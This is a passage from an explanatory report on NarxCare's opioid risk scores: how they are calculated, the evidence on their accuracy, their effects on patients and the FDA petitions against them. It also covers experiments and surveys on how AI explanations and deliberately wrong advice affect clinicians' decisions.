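A Narx Score is a weighted average with an extra digit at the end. The opioid score uses five factors: the number of prescribers, the number of pharmacies, the total opioid dose, the total sedative dose and the number of days on which prescriptions overlapped. The software converts opioid doses to morphine equivalents so that it can add different drugs together. It measures each factor over the past 60 days, six months, one year and two years.

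Next, the software looks up each result in a reference table and replaces it with a value from 0 to 99, which is roughly the percentage of people in the PDMP with a lower figure. In one of the manual's examples, the equivalent of 1,050 milligrams of morphine over 60 days becomes 65, and 4,800 milligrams becomes 90. The same count gets a lower value over a longer period, so recent prescriptions matter more. Bamboo Health works through the rest of the calculation for a sample patient who had 15 prescribers in a year. Her values for prescribers over the four periods are 85, 76, 84 and 64, which average 77. The software averages the other factors in the same way and multiplies each average by a weight:

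| Factor | Average over the four periods | Weight | Average × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Overlapping days | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| Prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 504 |

Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63. The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the software puts a 2 at the end, making her score 632. This last digit makes scores awkward to compare, because a patient with a 639 has nine active prescriptions, while one with a 640 has none.

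The sample patient's first two digits, 63, indicate a score near the very top. In the state whose figures Bamboo Health gives, 78% of people score 200 or less and about 1% score 600 or more. The digits are easy to misread because the company calls them a percentile score, which suggests that the patient is only moderately above the middle. They are an average of percentiles, and few people are high on every factor at once, so an average of 63 is much rarer than a percentile of 63.

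Kate Nicholson of the National Pain Advocacy Center objects, in *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes*, that patients treated in a group practice can look as if they had gone to several prescribers. Under the formula, the sample patient's score would fall from 632 to 532 if all 15 of her prescribers worked in one clinic and the software ignored them completely. That is a large drop, but her score would still be high, with about 59% of the weighted total coming from the opioid dose.

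Bamboo Health acknowledges that very different histories can produce the same Narx Score. One patient may take a high dose prescribed by a single doctor, and another may get small amounts from many. A patient can also have a score for a type of drug they never received. In one of the manual's cases, a woman who has taken only sedatives has an opioid score of 30. The company adds these points as an "awareness value" because taking opioids and sedatives together is dangerous. A doctor who did not know this might search the record for an opioid prescription that does not exist.

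A doctor could use the manual to repeat the averaging but not the step before it, because Bamboo Health prints only examples of its reference tables and bases the values on each PDMP's own population. The manual is also inconsistent about the time periods. Its worked example uses the four listed above, but an earlier page lists two months, six months, 180 days and 365 days, although six months and 180 days are practically the same.

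### The Overdose Risk Score

The Overdose Risk Score is meant to indicate how likely a patient is to die of an accidental overdose. Bamboo Health created it by training a logistic regression on past deaths, whereas a Narx Score uses a fixed formula to describe a patient's exposure to drugs. The training data covered more than 5,000 people in a Midwestern state who died of an overdose between 2013 and 2016, and about 500,000 people of similar age and the same gender who were using prescribed controlled drugs and did not die of an overdose.

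The model has nine inputs. The opioid dose over the past year has the most influence, at about 25% to 30%, followed by the number of pharmacies the patient used in two years. The other seven are further measures of opioid dose, sedative dose and number of prescribers, and three of them count for less than 1% each. A doctor could follow a formula of this size. But Bamboo Health has published only the approximate importance of some inputs, not the weights, so in Burrell's terms the opacity comes almost entirely from secrecy.

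Starting treatment for opioid addiction can raise a patient's risk score. The standard drugs, buprenorphine and methadone, are opioids, and the model counts them toward the total dose when they appear in the PDMP. Bamboo Health warns clinicians to check for this. It also reports that 7% of the people in the training data who died had been taking such drugs, compared with 23% in later data from another state.

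By September 2023, some users had a second version of the score, with different inputs and weights. Bamboo Health described it in a separate document and encouraged other users to ask about switching. Two doctors could therefore see Overdose Risk Scores for the same patient that came from different models.

### Which data enter each score

Sources disagree about whether NarxCare uses anything besides prescriptions. Early in *Dosing Discrimination*, Oliva writes that Bamboo Health admits gathering information from health records, court records, and criminal and sexual trauma histories. Her more detailed account is less definite, listing what PDMP data "may include", such as drug arrests, child welfare cases, insurance claims and the method of payment.

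Bamboo Health is more specific in the 2023 manual, where it states that the Overdose Risk Score uses only PDMP data. All nine of the score's inputs are prescription measures, and the table compares them with the factors in the Narx Scores.

| Data | Narx Scores | Overdose Risk Score, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid and sedative doses | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers of prescribers and pharmacies | Yes | Yes |
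| Overlapping prescriptions | Yes | Not listed |
| Stimulants | Yes, in a separate score | No |
| Diagnoses, health records or insurance claims | Not listed | Not listed |
| Arrests, convictions or court records | Not listed | Not listed |

The accounts differ partly because they date from different times and use "data" in different senses. Some states keep criminal justice records in their PDMPs, and as recently as 2020 state programs were telling users that NarxCare would add other sources. A platform can store or display such information without using it in a score. The manual is the best available evidence about the first version of the Overdose Risk Score, and it indicates that the score used only prescription data. It does not establish what data the second version uses, and nobody outside the company can check either version.

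Even researchers who work with the score describe it differently from the manual. *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use* (Emara, Santana and colleagues, 2021) says it covers stimulants and overlapping prescriptions, neither of which is among the manual's nine inputs.

### Bamboo Health's own accuracy figures

Bamboo Health reports that the Overdose Risk Score has a precision of 75%, a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 81%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom a tool correctly leaves unflagged. These figures are consistent only if half of the people in the calculation had died of an overdose. In the full training data, about 1% had. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision in that group would be about 3%. That means about 3 in 100 flagged patients would have died of an overdose, far fewer than the three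 in four a doctor might infer from the reported precision.

The company also tested the score on people from a second state, covering 2017 to 2023. Sensitivity there was 63% and specificity 41%, so the model flagged 63% of the people who died and 59% of those who did not. That is barely better than flagging people at random. The manual does not give the cut-off behind either set of figures, but it does give the number of people in each range of scores, which allows a comparison at 300:

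| | Training state, 2013–2016 | Second state, 2017–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People who died and had scored 300 or more | 2,470 of 5,247 (47%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| People who did not die and had scored 300 or more | 73,428 of 525,247 (14%) | 5,000 of 32,000 (16%) |
| Deaths among all people with 300 or more | 3.3% | 2.0% |

High scores were associated with a higher risk of death in both states, but much less strongly in the second. Bamboo Health points out that the second group was small and that illegal opioids, which PDMPs do not record, had by then become a much larger cause of overdose deaths. The second explanation is plausible, but it means the score measures a shrinking part of the danger. In ordinary practice, a smaller share of high-scoring patients would die than the table shows, because deaths are far more common in the company's data than in a typical group of patients.

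### Studies by other researchers

Bamboo Health's main evidence for the Narx Scores is a peer-reviewed study by Gerald Cochran and colleagues, which the company describes as independent and funded by the National Institutes of Health. The researchers recruited 1,523 people picking up opioid prescriptions at 19 Kroger pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. They compared each person's opioid score with their answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use, and concluded that the score could serve as a first screen.

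That is reasonable support for using the score to decide whom to ask more questions, but weaker support for refusing a prescription. The score wrongly classed 17% of people as at risk and missed 13%, and its agreement with the questionnaire, after allowing for chance, was only 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. People with severe pain and people who were retired or disabled were among the most likely to have a high score without reporting misuse. The study did not track overdoses or test the Overdose Risk Score.

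Emara and colleagues used the Overdose Risk Score in a study of 4,326 patients who had a knee replaced at the Cleveland Clinic's health system. They matched patients who scored 300 or more with similar patients who scored lower. Within 90 days, 11.5% of the high scorers were back in hospital, compared with 5.7% of the others. The high scorers were also about twice as likely to stay longer than two days. The score evidently contains useful information about patients' health, but it may just identify people with worse pain before surgery, and the study did not examine overdoses.

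McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found three public studies of the Overdose Risk Score's link to opioid-related outcomes, all in small groups of patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. In those studies, the score predicted outcomes somewhat, about as well as simple warning signs did. None of the studies examined whether it worked equally well for different groups of patients. No one had tested whether showing clinicians the score prevents overdoses or improves treatment, which McElfresh and colleagues consider the most serious gap.

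For comparison, the critics describe STORM, a tool that the Veterans Health Administration built to estimate its patients' risk of overdose or suicide. Its developers tested it on 1,135,601 patients, nearly everyone in that health system who had an opioid prescription in 2010, and researchers later studied its effects in randomized evaluations. Several of the critics work for the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs that system, but they also report that STORM predicts less well for older, female and non-white veterans and that its developers had updated it only once.

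### The attempt to rebuild the score

Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI*, tried to reconstruct the Overdose Risk Score from the manual. They computed the published inputs, as far as their data allowed, from California's PDMP and a national database of insurance claims. They then trained logistic regressions and more complex models, such as boosted trees and neural networks, on these inputs. They also added information about patients' neighborhoods, including income and education.

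None of their models came close to the company's figures. Precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, against the reported 0.75. They also calculated F1, which combines precision and sensitivity in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Bamboo Health's figures give an F1 of 0.65, while the reconstructions scored between 0.02 and 0.39. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome may have leaked into its training data.

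A simpler explanation for most of the gap could be that the outcome was much rarer in the new data, which by itself lowers precision. About 1% of patients in the California data had the outcome, compared with about 11% in the claims data behind the 0.75. The table shows the results of applying Bamboo Health's reported sensitivity and specificity to groups with those rates.

| Share of patients with the outcome | Precision | F1 |
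|---|---|---|
| 50%, as the company's figures imply | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 11%, as in the claims data | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 1%, as in the California data | 0.03 | 0.06 |

If the researchers tested their models on data with the original proportions, a tool with the accuracy that Bamboo Health reports would have produced results within the range they found. In that case, the low precision is poor evidence that the company left something out of the manual.

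The reconstructions also predicted different events. In California, the outcome was starting medication for opioid addiction, because the PDMP contains no diagnoses or deaths. In the claims data, it was a diagnosis code for an opioid-related problem. Neither outcome is an overdose death. The claims data also had no pharmacy identifiers, so those models lacked the second most important input. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these differences limit the comparison, and do not claim that NarxCare's scores are wrong.

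They did show that the manual is not detailed enough for anyone to check the company's results. The manual's second-state figures are stronger evidence against the score because they come from the model itself and concern actual deaths.

Outside researchers could run a similar test without knowing the formula. The Cleveland team obtained patients' scores from their medical records. A large health system, or several together, could match a past year's scores with later death certificates, as the Michigan team matched Epic's sepsis scores with cases of sepsis. Overdose deaths are rare, so the test would need hundreds of thousands of patients.

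### Effects on patients and prescribers

Elizabeth Amirault, a 34-year-old with chronic pain, told KFF Health News about a visit to a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana, in August 2022. She recalled that as she waited for a scan before a hip replacement, a nurse practitioner told her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She had never heard of the score. LAist also quotes Beverly Schechtman of the Doctor Patient Forum, a patients' group, who says many members have lost access to medication and worries that database warnings are often the cause.

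These accounts show that some clinicians treat the score as a reason to refuse, but not how often that happens or what the same clinicians would have done with only the list of prescriptions. Opioid prescribing was already falling, and PDMP records can lead to refusals without any score. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has warned that some practices have dismissed patients because of PDMP information and that proprietary risk scores could lead to biased results.

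Oliva argues that doctors cannot freely ignore the scores because the DEA uses PDMP data to look for doctors who prescribe too much, and a doctor who is investigated can lose her license. A doctor who refuses a high-scoring patient takes little legal risk, but the patient may be left in pain or turn to illegal drugs.

Bamboo Health repeatedly warns clinicians in its manual not to use any of the information as the "sole justification" for providing or refusing medication, but a doctor cannot tell from this warning how much weight to give the score. McElfresh and colleagues found that the company's earlier documents contradicted each other on this point. Marketing materials described the Overdose Risk Score as a way of raising awareness, while user guides recommended specific actions for different ranges of scores.

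The American Medical Association has encouraged Bamboo Health to submit its algorithms to peer review. The company says on its website that it gives its clients information about them. Patients are not clients, and Schechtman complains that they cannot see, challenge or correct a score. A doctor may at least find a wrong PDMP entry in the prescription list, but neither doctor nor patient can tell whether the software has given a correct entry too much weight.

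### The petitions to the FDA

Two groups have petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act on NarxCare. The Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit, filed the first petition on May 1, 2023. It asked the agency to declare the software a misbranded medical device, send Bamboo Health a warning letter and order a recall. The petitioners argued that NarxCare had changed medical practice and denied patients treatment they might need, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023).

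The FDA denied the petition on July 21, 2023. Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that the reason was procedural, because the agency does not accept requests for enforcement through citizen petitions. The denial was therefore not a finding that the software was safe or exempt from regulation. Inside Health Policy reported that the agency also promised to investigate the matter.

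The Doctor Patient Forum filed the second petition on March 11, 2025, asking the FDA to classify and regulate NarxCare as a medical device. The group also wants companies to disclose such algorithms for independent review. The petition drew more than 1,000 public comments. Bamboo Health maintains that Congress excluded this kind of software from FDA oversight, a claim that depends on the agency's test for unregulated decision support. *CDRH Petitions*, the FDA's public list, showed no response to the petition at the end of April 2026.

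## Experiments on how explanations change clinicians' decisions

A doctor who sees a NarxCare score has to decide how much weight to give it, and an explanation is supposed to help with such decisions. To test whether it does, researchers have clinicians judge cases alone, with an AI system's advice, and with the advice plus an explanation. They then compare the last two conditions to see whether the explanation improved decisions beyond the advice alone.

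### The 2023 experiment with a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an influential experiment in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who worked in 13 US states according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. All saw the AI model's ratings of the three diagnoses, and half also saw heat maps.

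The clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. That 1.5-point difference is small, and the university's account gives no margins of error.

Jabbour and colleagues also showed each clinician three cases with predictions from models they had biased on purpose. One model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heat maps did not prevent this drop, even though they highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

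In the computational tests, it was often unclear whether a strange heat map reflected a bad explanation or a bad model. In this experiment, the researchers knew that the model relied on age, and the map correctly highlighted bone. Clinicians had the information they needed to reject the advice, but many still followed it. According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who has never worked with heat maps may not realize that color on the collarbone is a reason to ignore the prediction.

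### Planting errors to detect automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An experiment cannot detect this bias if the advice is always right, because a clinician who checks every suggestion will give the same answers as one who checks none. Researchers therefore make some of the advice wrong, without telling participants which cases are affected, and count how often they follow the wrong advice.

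*Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, reports a mammography experiment that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

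| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. The table does not include readings made without a suggestion, so the drop in accuracy combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure unaided accuracy, and wrong advice pushed accuracy well below that baseline.

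The choice of cases can also distort the result. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, participants checked chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs. They received right recommendations for 18 X-rays and wrong ones for 6, and the recommendation for each X-ray was the same for every participant. If people did worse on those six, the wrong advice may have misled them, or the images may have been harder. A better design gives half the participants right advice about an image and the other half wrong advice about the same image.

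Researchers can also plant errors in the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* showed clinicians an AI system's insulin dose with scrambled reasons that paired patient features with the wrong contributions. The clinicians were not told that the reasons were scrambled. If scrambled reasons increase confidence as much as real ones do, clinicians are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content. The test covered only 10 cases, too few for a firm estimate.

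### How an explanation can raise trust without improving decisions

Experiments on explanations measure accuracy (the share of final decisions that are correct), stated trust (what clinicians report on a questionnaire) or appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice). One of these can rise while another falls.

Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who sees only its answers accepts 68 of the 80 right ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. When each answer comes with a fluent explanation, she accepts 76 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. For simplicity, assume she reaches the correct diagnosis whenever she rejects a wrong answer and misses it whenever she rejects a right one.

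| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| **Correct decisions (of 100)** | **80** | **80** |
| Advice accepted (of 100) | 76 | 92 |

The doctor now accepts 92 suggestions instead of 76, and she would probably say on a questionnaire that she trusts the tool more. Her accuracy has not changed, because the explanation led her to accept eight more right answers and eight more wrong ones.

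A persuasive explanation improves her decisions overall if the tool is accurate enough, and does the most harm where the tool is least accurate. If the tool is right in 90 cases out of 100 and she behaves the same way, the explanation increases her correct decisions from about 83 to 88. If the tool moves to another hospital and is right in only 60 cases, the explanation reduces her correct decisions from 75 to 65.

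Some of this pattern appears in studies of dermatologists diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer. The first study's title states its finding, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023). A follow-up by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked dermatologists' eye movements. It attributes a substantial improvement in accuracy to AI advice and a further increase in confidence and trust to the explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although a fair number of the explanations contained errors.

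### The Oxford experiment

Supporters of explainable AI often argue that explanations increase trust, trust increases reliance, and reliance improves decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues at Oxford tested each of these steps in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and one trainee doctor in obstetrics estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each judged 65 images unaided, then with a model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between rounds. Like the networks from Rudin's group, the model compared parts of each scan with parts of stored training images, and the explanation showed the closest matches.

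| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The model's estimate reduced the clinicians' error (p = 0.008). Their error fell by a further 1.4 days when the explanation was added, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6), as could the changes in agreement, trust and appropriate reliance. Only confidence rose significantly with the explanation, by 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

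The explanation's effect varied widely between participants. Six improved with it, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. The 95% confidence interval for the average change, calculated from these ten changes, runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days, so the results are compatible with either a useful benefit or a modest harm.

Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Participants who said afterward that the explanations had helped them tended to improve (correlation of 0.74). But Nicolson and colleagues note that an earlier study of prescribing found no link between how useful doctors said an explanation was and how much it influenced them.

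A fetal age is a number, so advice about it is more or less accurate, not simply right or wrong. The Oxford team therefore compared the model's error with the clinician's own first error. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old, a sonographer first guesses 180, and the model's estimate is 195. Moving toward the model is appropriate because the model was closer, and staying at 180 is under-reliance. If she had first guessed 198 and the model's estimate were 210, moving toward it would be over-reliance. The team measured how far people moved with a ratio called the weight of advice:

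weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

A sonographer who moves from 180 to 190 when the model's estimate is 195 has gone 10/15 of the way to that estimate, so her weight of advice is 0.67. The average was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, which again was not a significant difference.

A high score on this measure of appropriate reliance does not establish that a clinician can tell good advice from bad. The model's average error on its own was 9.4 days, far below the clinicians' 23.5, so a clinician who copied it every time would have followed the better estimate in most cases and scored well. In this experiment, however, clinicians who saw explanations under-relied on the model more than twice as often as they over-relied on it.

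Other features of the experiment limit what it can show about explanations in general. Sonographers normally measure the head and use a growth chart, so estimating age by eye was unfamiliar, and none of them had used heat maps before. One complained that the colored areas were often unrelated to the scan. The explanation always came in the last round, so any improvement could also be due to practice.

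*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The increase from the prediction was significant, but the further increase from the map was not.

### Explanations written by language models

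Doctors with access to a language model do not necessarily use it well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without one. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. However, *AI Consilium* reports that meta-analyses published in 2026 found that clinicians with language models did better on average than unaided clinicians on several diagnostic measures, though results varied widely and publication bias remained a substantial risk.

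These trials compared having a language model with not having one, so they could not isolate the effect of an explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) did isolate it. A separate image network diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, and 153 primary care physicians each judged 12 of these photographs. They saw the network's prediction either alone or with a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The predictions were about 79% accurate in every group.

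Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. The plain prediction raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.8 to 34.9), and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7 points. The difference between the two gains was not significant, and its confidence interval ran from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same two gains from the published version of the study.

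Written explanations helped physicians judge how sure to be of their diagnoses. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, so this could be a benefit even if her own diagnoses are no better.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the physicians named the right disease only about one time in nine and their scores would hardly have fallen even if they had followed every wrong prediction. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives the conclusion some support, because the students were more likely to follow the AI. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*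 more cautiously describes the effect of the explanations as weakening sharply, but not disappearing, with clinical training.

The effect of wrong advice was much clearer among 623 people without medical training, who had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. They were right 69.7% of the time on their own.

| What they saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
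| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written explanations performed better overall because the AI was right in 10 of each person's 12 cases. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, the plain prediction would be the better choice below about 58% accuracy.

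The share of physicians classed as "deferential" was also 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's prediction and written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first, although final accuracy was similar for the two orders across the experiment. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the researchers classed physicians as deferential if they were correct only in cases where the AI was correct, and a weak diagnostician could meet that definition without deferring to the AI.

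Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a more favorable result. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

| GPT-4's output | First diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
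|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (interval 0.3 to 14.2). The researchers believe the reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures do not support this well, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as with the basic output (25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct). They also accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), which is not what careful checking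 would produce.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, so the group shown this reasoning received better advice as well as more explanation. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. After they adjusted for whether GPT-4 was correct, this group still did better. In the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, its accuracy was 94.0%, compared with 89.6% for the basic output, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. Restricting the analysis to these cases also removed the ones where the choice of format mattered most.

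The difference in design may explain why physicians gained least from written explanations in the dermatology study, while radiologists gained most from step-by-step reasoning. The dermatology explanations accompanied a prediction that another model had already made, so they could only change how the physician used it. In the radiology study, the reasoning could improve the diagnosis itself. The dermatology study is therefore better evidence about the effect of explanations, while the radiology study is more useful to a hospital choosing an output format.

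### From vignettes to patients

All of these experiments used vignettes, stored images or simulated patients, and none measured effects on patients' health. The MetroHealth trial of Epic's sepsis alert involved real patients but did not test an explanation. A physician looking at a photograph of a rash cannot touch the skin or ask when the rash appeared. On a ward, she would have more evidence to help her catch an error, but she would also have less time, and a mistake would matter more. It is hard to predict which of these differences would have the largest effect.

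Researchers are making the simulations more realistic. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians questioned a simulated patient by voice while an AI system offered suggestions. The patient was a language model playing a role that the researchers had written. The researchers counted how often physicians submitted a diagnosis that matched a wrong suggestion, an error they could make only if they saw the suggestion.

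The advice in experiments is also right more often than many alarms are in practice. In the studies with planted errors, about 70% to 80% of the suggestions were correct, whereas Epic's sepsis models produce several false alarms for every true one. Nurses who see that many false alarms may learn to dismiss alarms altogether, and then the greater danger is under-reliance. Experiments in which the AI is usually right provide little evidence about that danger.

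Participants typically used an AI system for one session, or for a few in the Oxford study. In the mammography experiment, ten correct suggestions in a row were enough to establish the system's credibility. Over months of use, clinicians might learn where a tool fails, or they might stop checking it. An update could also make what they had learned outdated.

Small samples make it difficult to say who is most at risk. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that further training strongly protected against automation bias in breast imaging (odds ratio 0.09), but it involved only 20 residents and used written descriptions instead of images. The review that describes the neurosurgeons' experiment rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Much of the other research records what clinicians say they want. Of the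 22 studies reviewed in *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 17 were qualitative.

### Telling clinicians about the tool and its data

Clinicians could be told how well a tool performs instead of how it reached an answer. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared these approaches by giving 121 participants AI advice with either the tool's performance figures, the contribution of each feature, or similar examples. Average sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three groups, compared with 0.10 when participants used a conventional scoring rule. The AI advice evidently improved sensitivity, but explanations of individual cases improved it no more than performance figures did.

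Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, plan a randomized study that varies how much physicians learn about an AI tool, the clinical risk, and the tool's result. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) examines the effect of telling lay users, rather than clinicians, about a model's limitations. Neither tests what happens when a clinician learns that a score came from a claims supplier or that an input was missing.

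None of the experiments with clinicians described above varied what participants knew about the origin of the data, so the effect of disclosing third-party data appears largely untested. Results from X-rays and photographs may not carry over. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, and a nurse who doubts a purchased score has no claims records to check, whereas a radiologist can look at the image again.

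Researchers could test this with the readmission formula. Nurses would review a series of patients, each with an estimated risk of readmission. Some estimates would be sound, while others would be based on another patient's claims or on an average the software entered because no score arrived. Half of the nurses would see only the estimate, and the other half would also see a note about its source, such as "purchased score missing, average used". If the note led nurses to question the faulty estimates and still act on the sound ones, it would have helped them judge which estimates to rely on. If they became equally suspicious of both, it would only have lowered their trust.

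## What clinicians say in surveys and interviews

In the experiments, researchers chose an explanation and measured what clinicians did with it. Surveys and interviews let clinicians say what they want to know, including where a number came from. Most of their answers are opinions about tools they have never used, so the answers are better evidence of what clinicians ask for than of what would help them.

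### Testing, transparency and trust

The American Medical Association, the main professional body for US doctors, surveyed 1,692 doctors in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. When asked what would help bring AI into their practice, doctors most often rated validation of safety and efficacy (88%) and assurances about data privacy (86%) as important. 85% wanted to be consulted about adopting AI or to be responsible for it, and 92% wanted more training.

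The widely reported figure that 81% of doctors use AI comes from this survey and is too high, because it combines the 72% who used AI for at least one task with another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. More doctors used it to summarize research (39%) or patients' charts (28%) than to help with diagnosis (17%). More than three-quarters said AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients. They may not think as well of risk scores, because a doctor can check a summary against the chart but has nothing similar for checking a purchased score.

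Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11 for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*. Most of those surveyed worked in emergency or intensive care, where clinicians are more likely to work with risk scores. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

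The 32-point gap, which Darla and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians' trust depends on transparency, comes from two questions about different things. A clinician may consider today's tools unreliable and also expect to trust a tool more if she understood it, without believing that an explanation would make it more reliable. The answers also don't show that the extra trust would be deserved, since some experiments found that explanations raised trust without improving decisions. Most respondents (79%) agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk.

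Their trust also depended on how sick the patient was. Three-quarters would trust AI's recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for one in intensive care and 47% for one who was getting worse, the kind of patient sepsis alerts are meant for.

The answers were less consistent when the researchers asked about particular decisions. Antibiotic selection was the most popular use for AI in the survey, where 41 people chose it. But when five clinicians (doctors and advanced practice providers) worked through a septic shock scenario, they were skeptical of AI for choosing antibiotics in a simple case and more open to it for complicated decisions later in treatment. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference is a reason not to read much into answers to a general question about trust.

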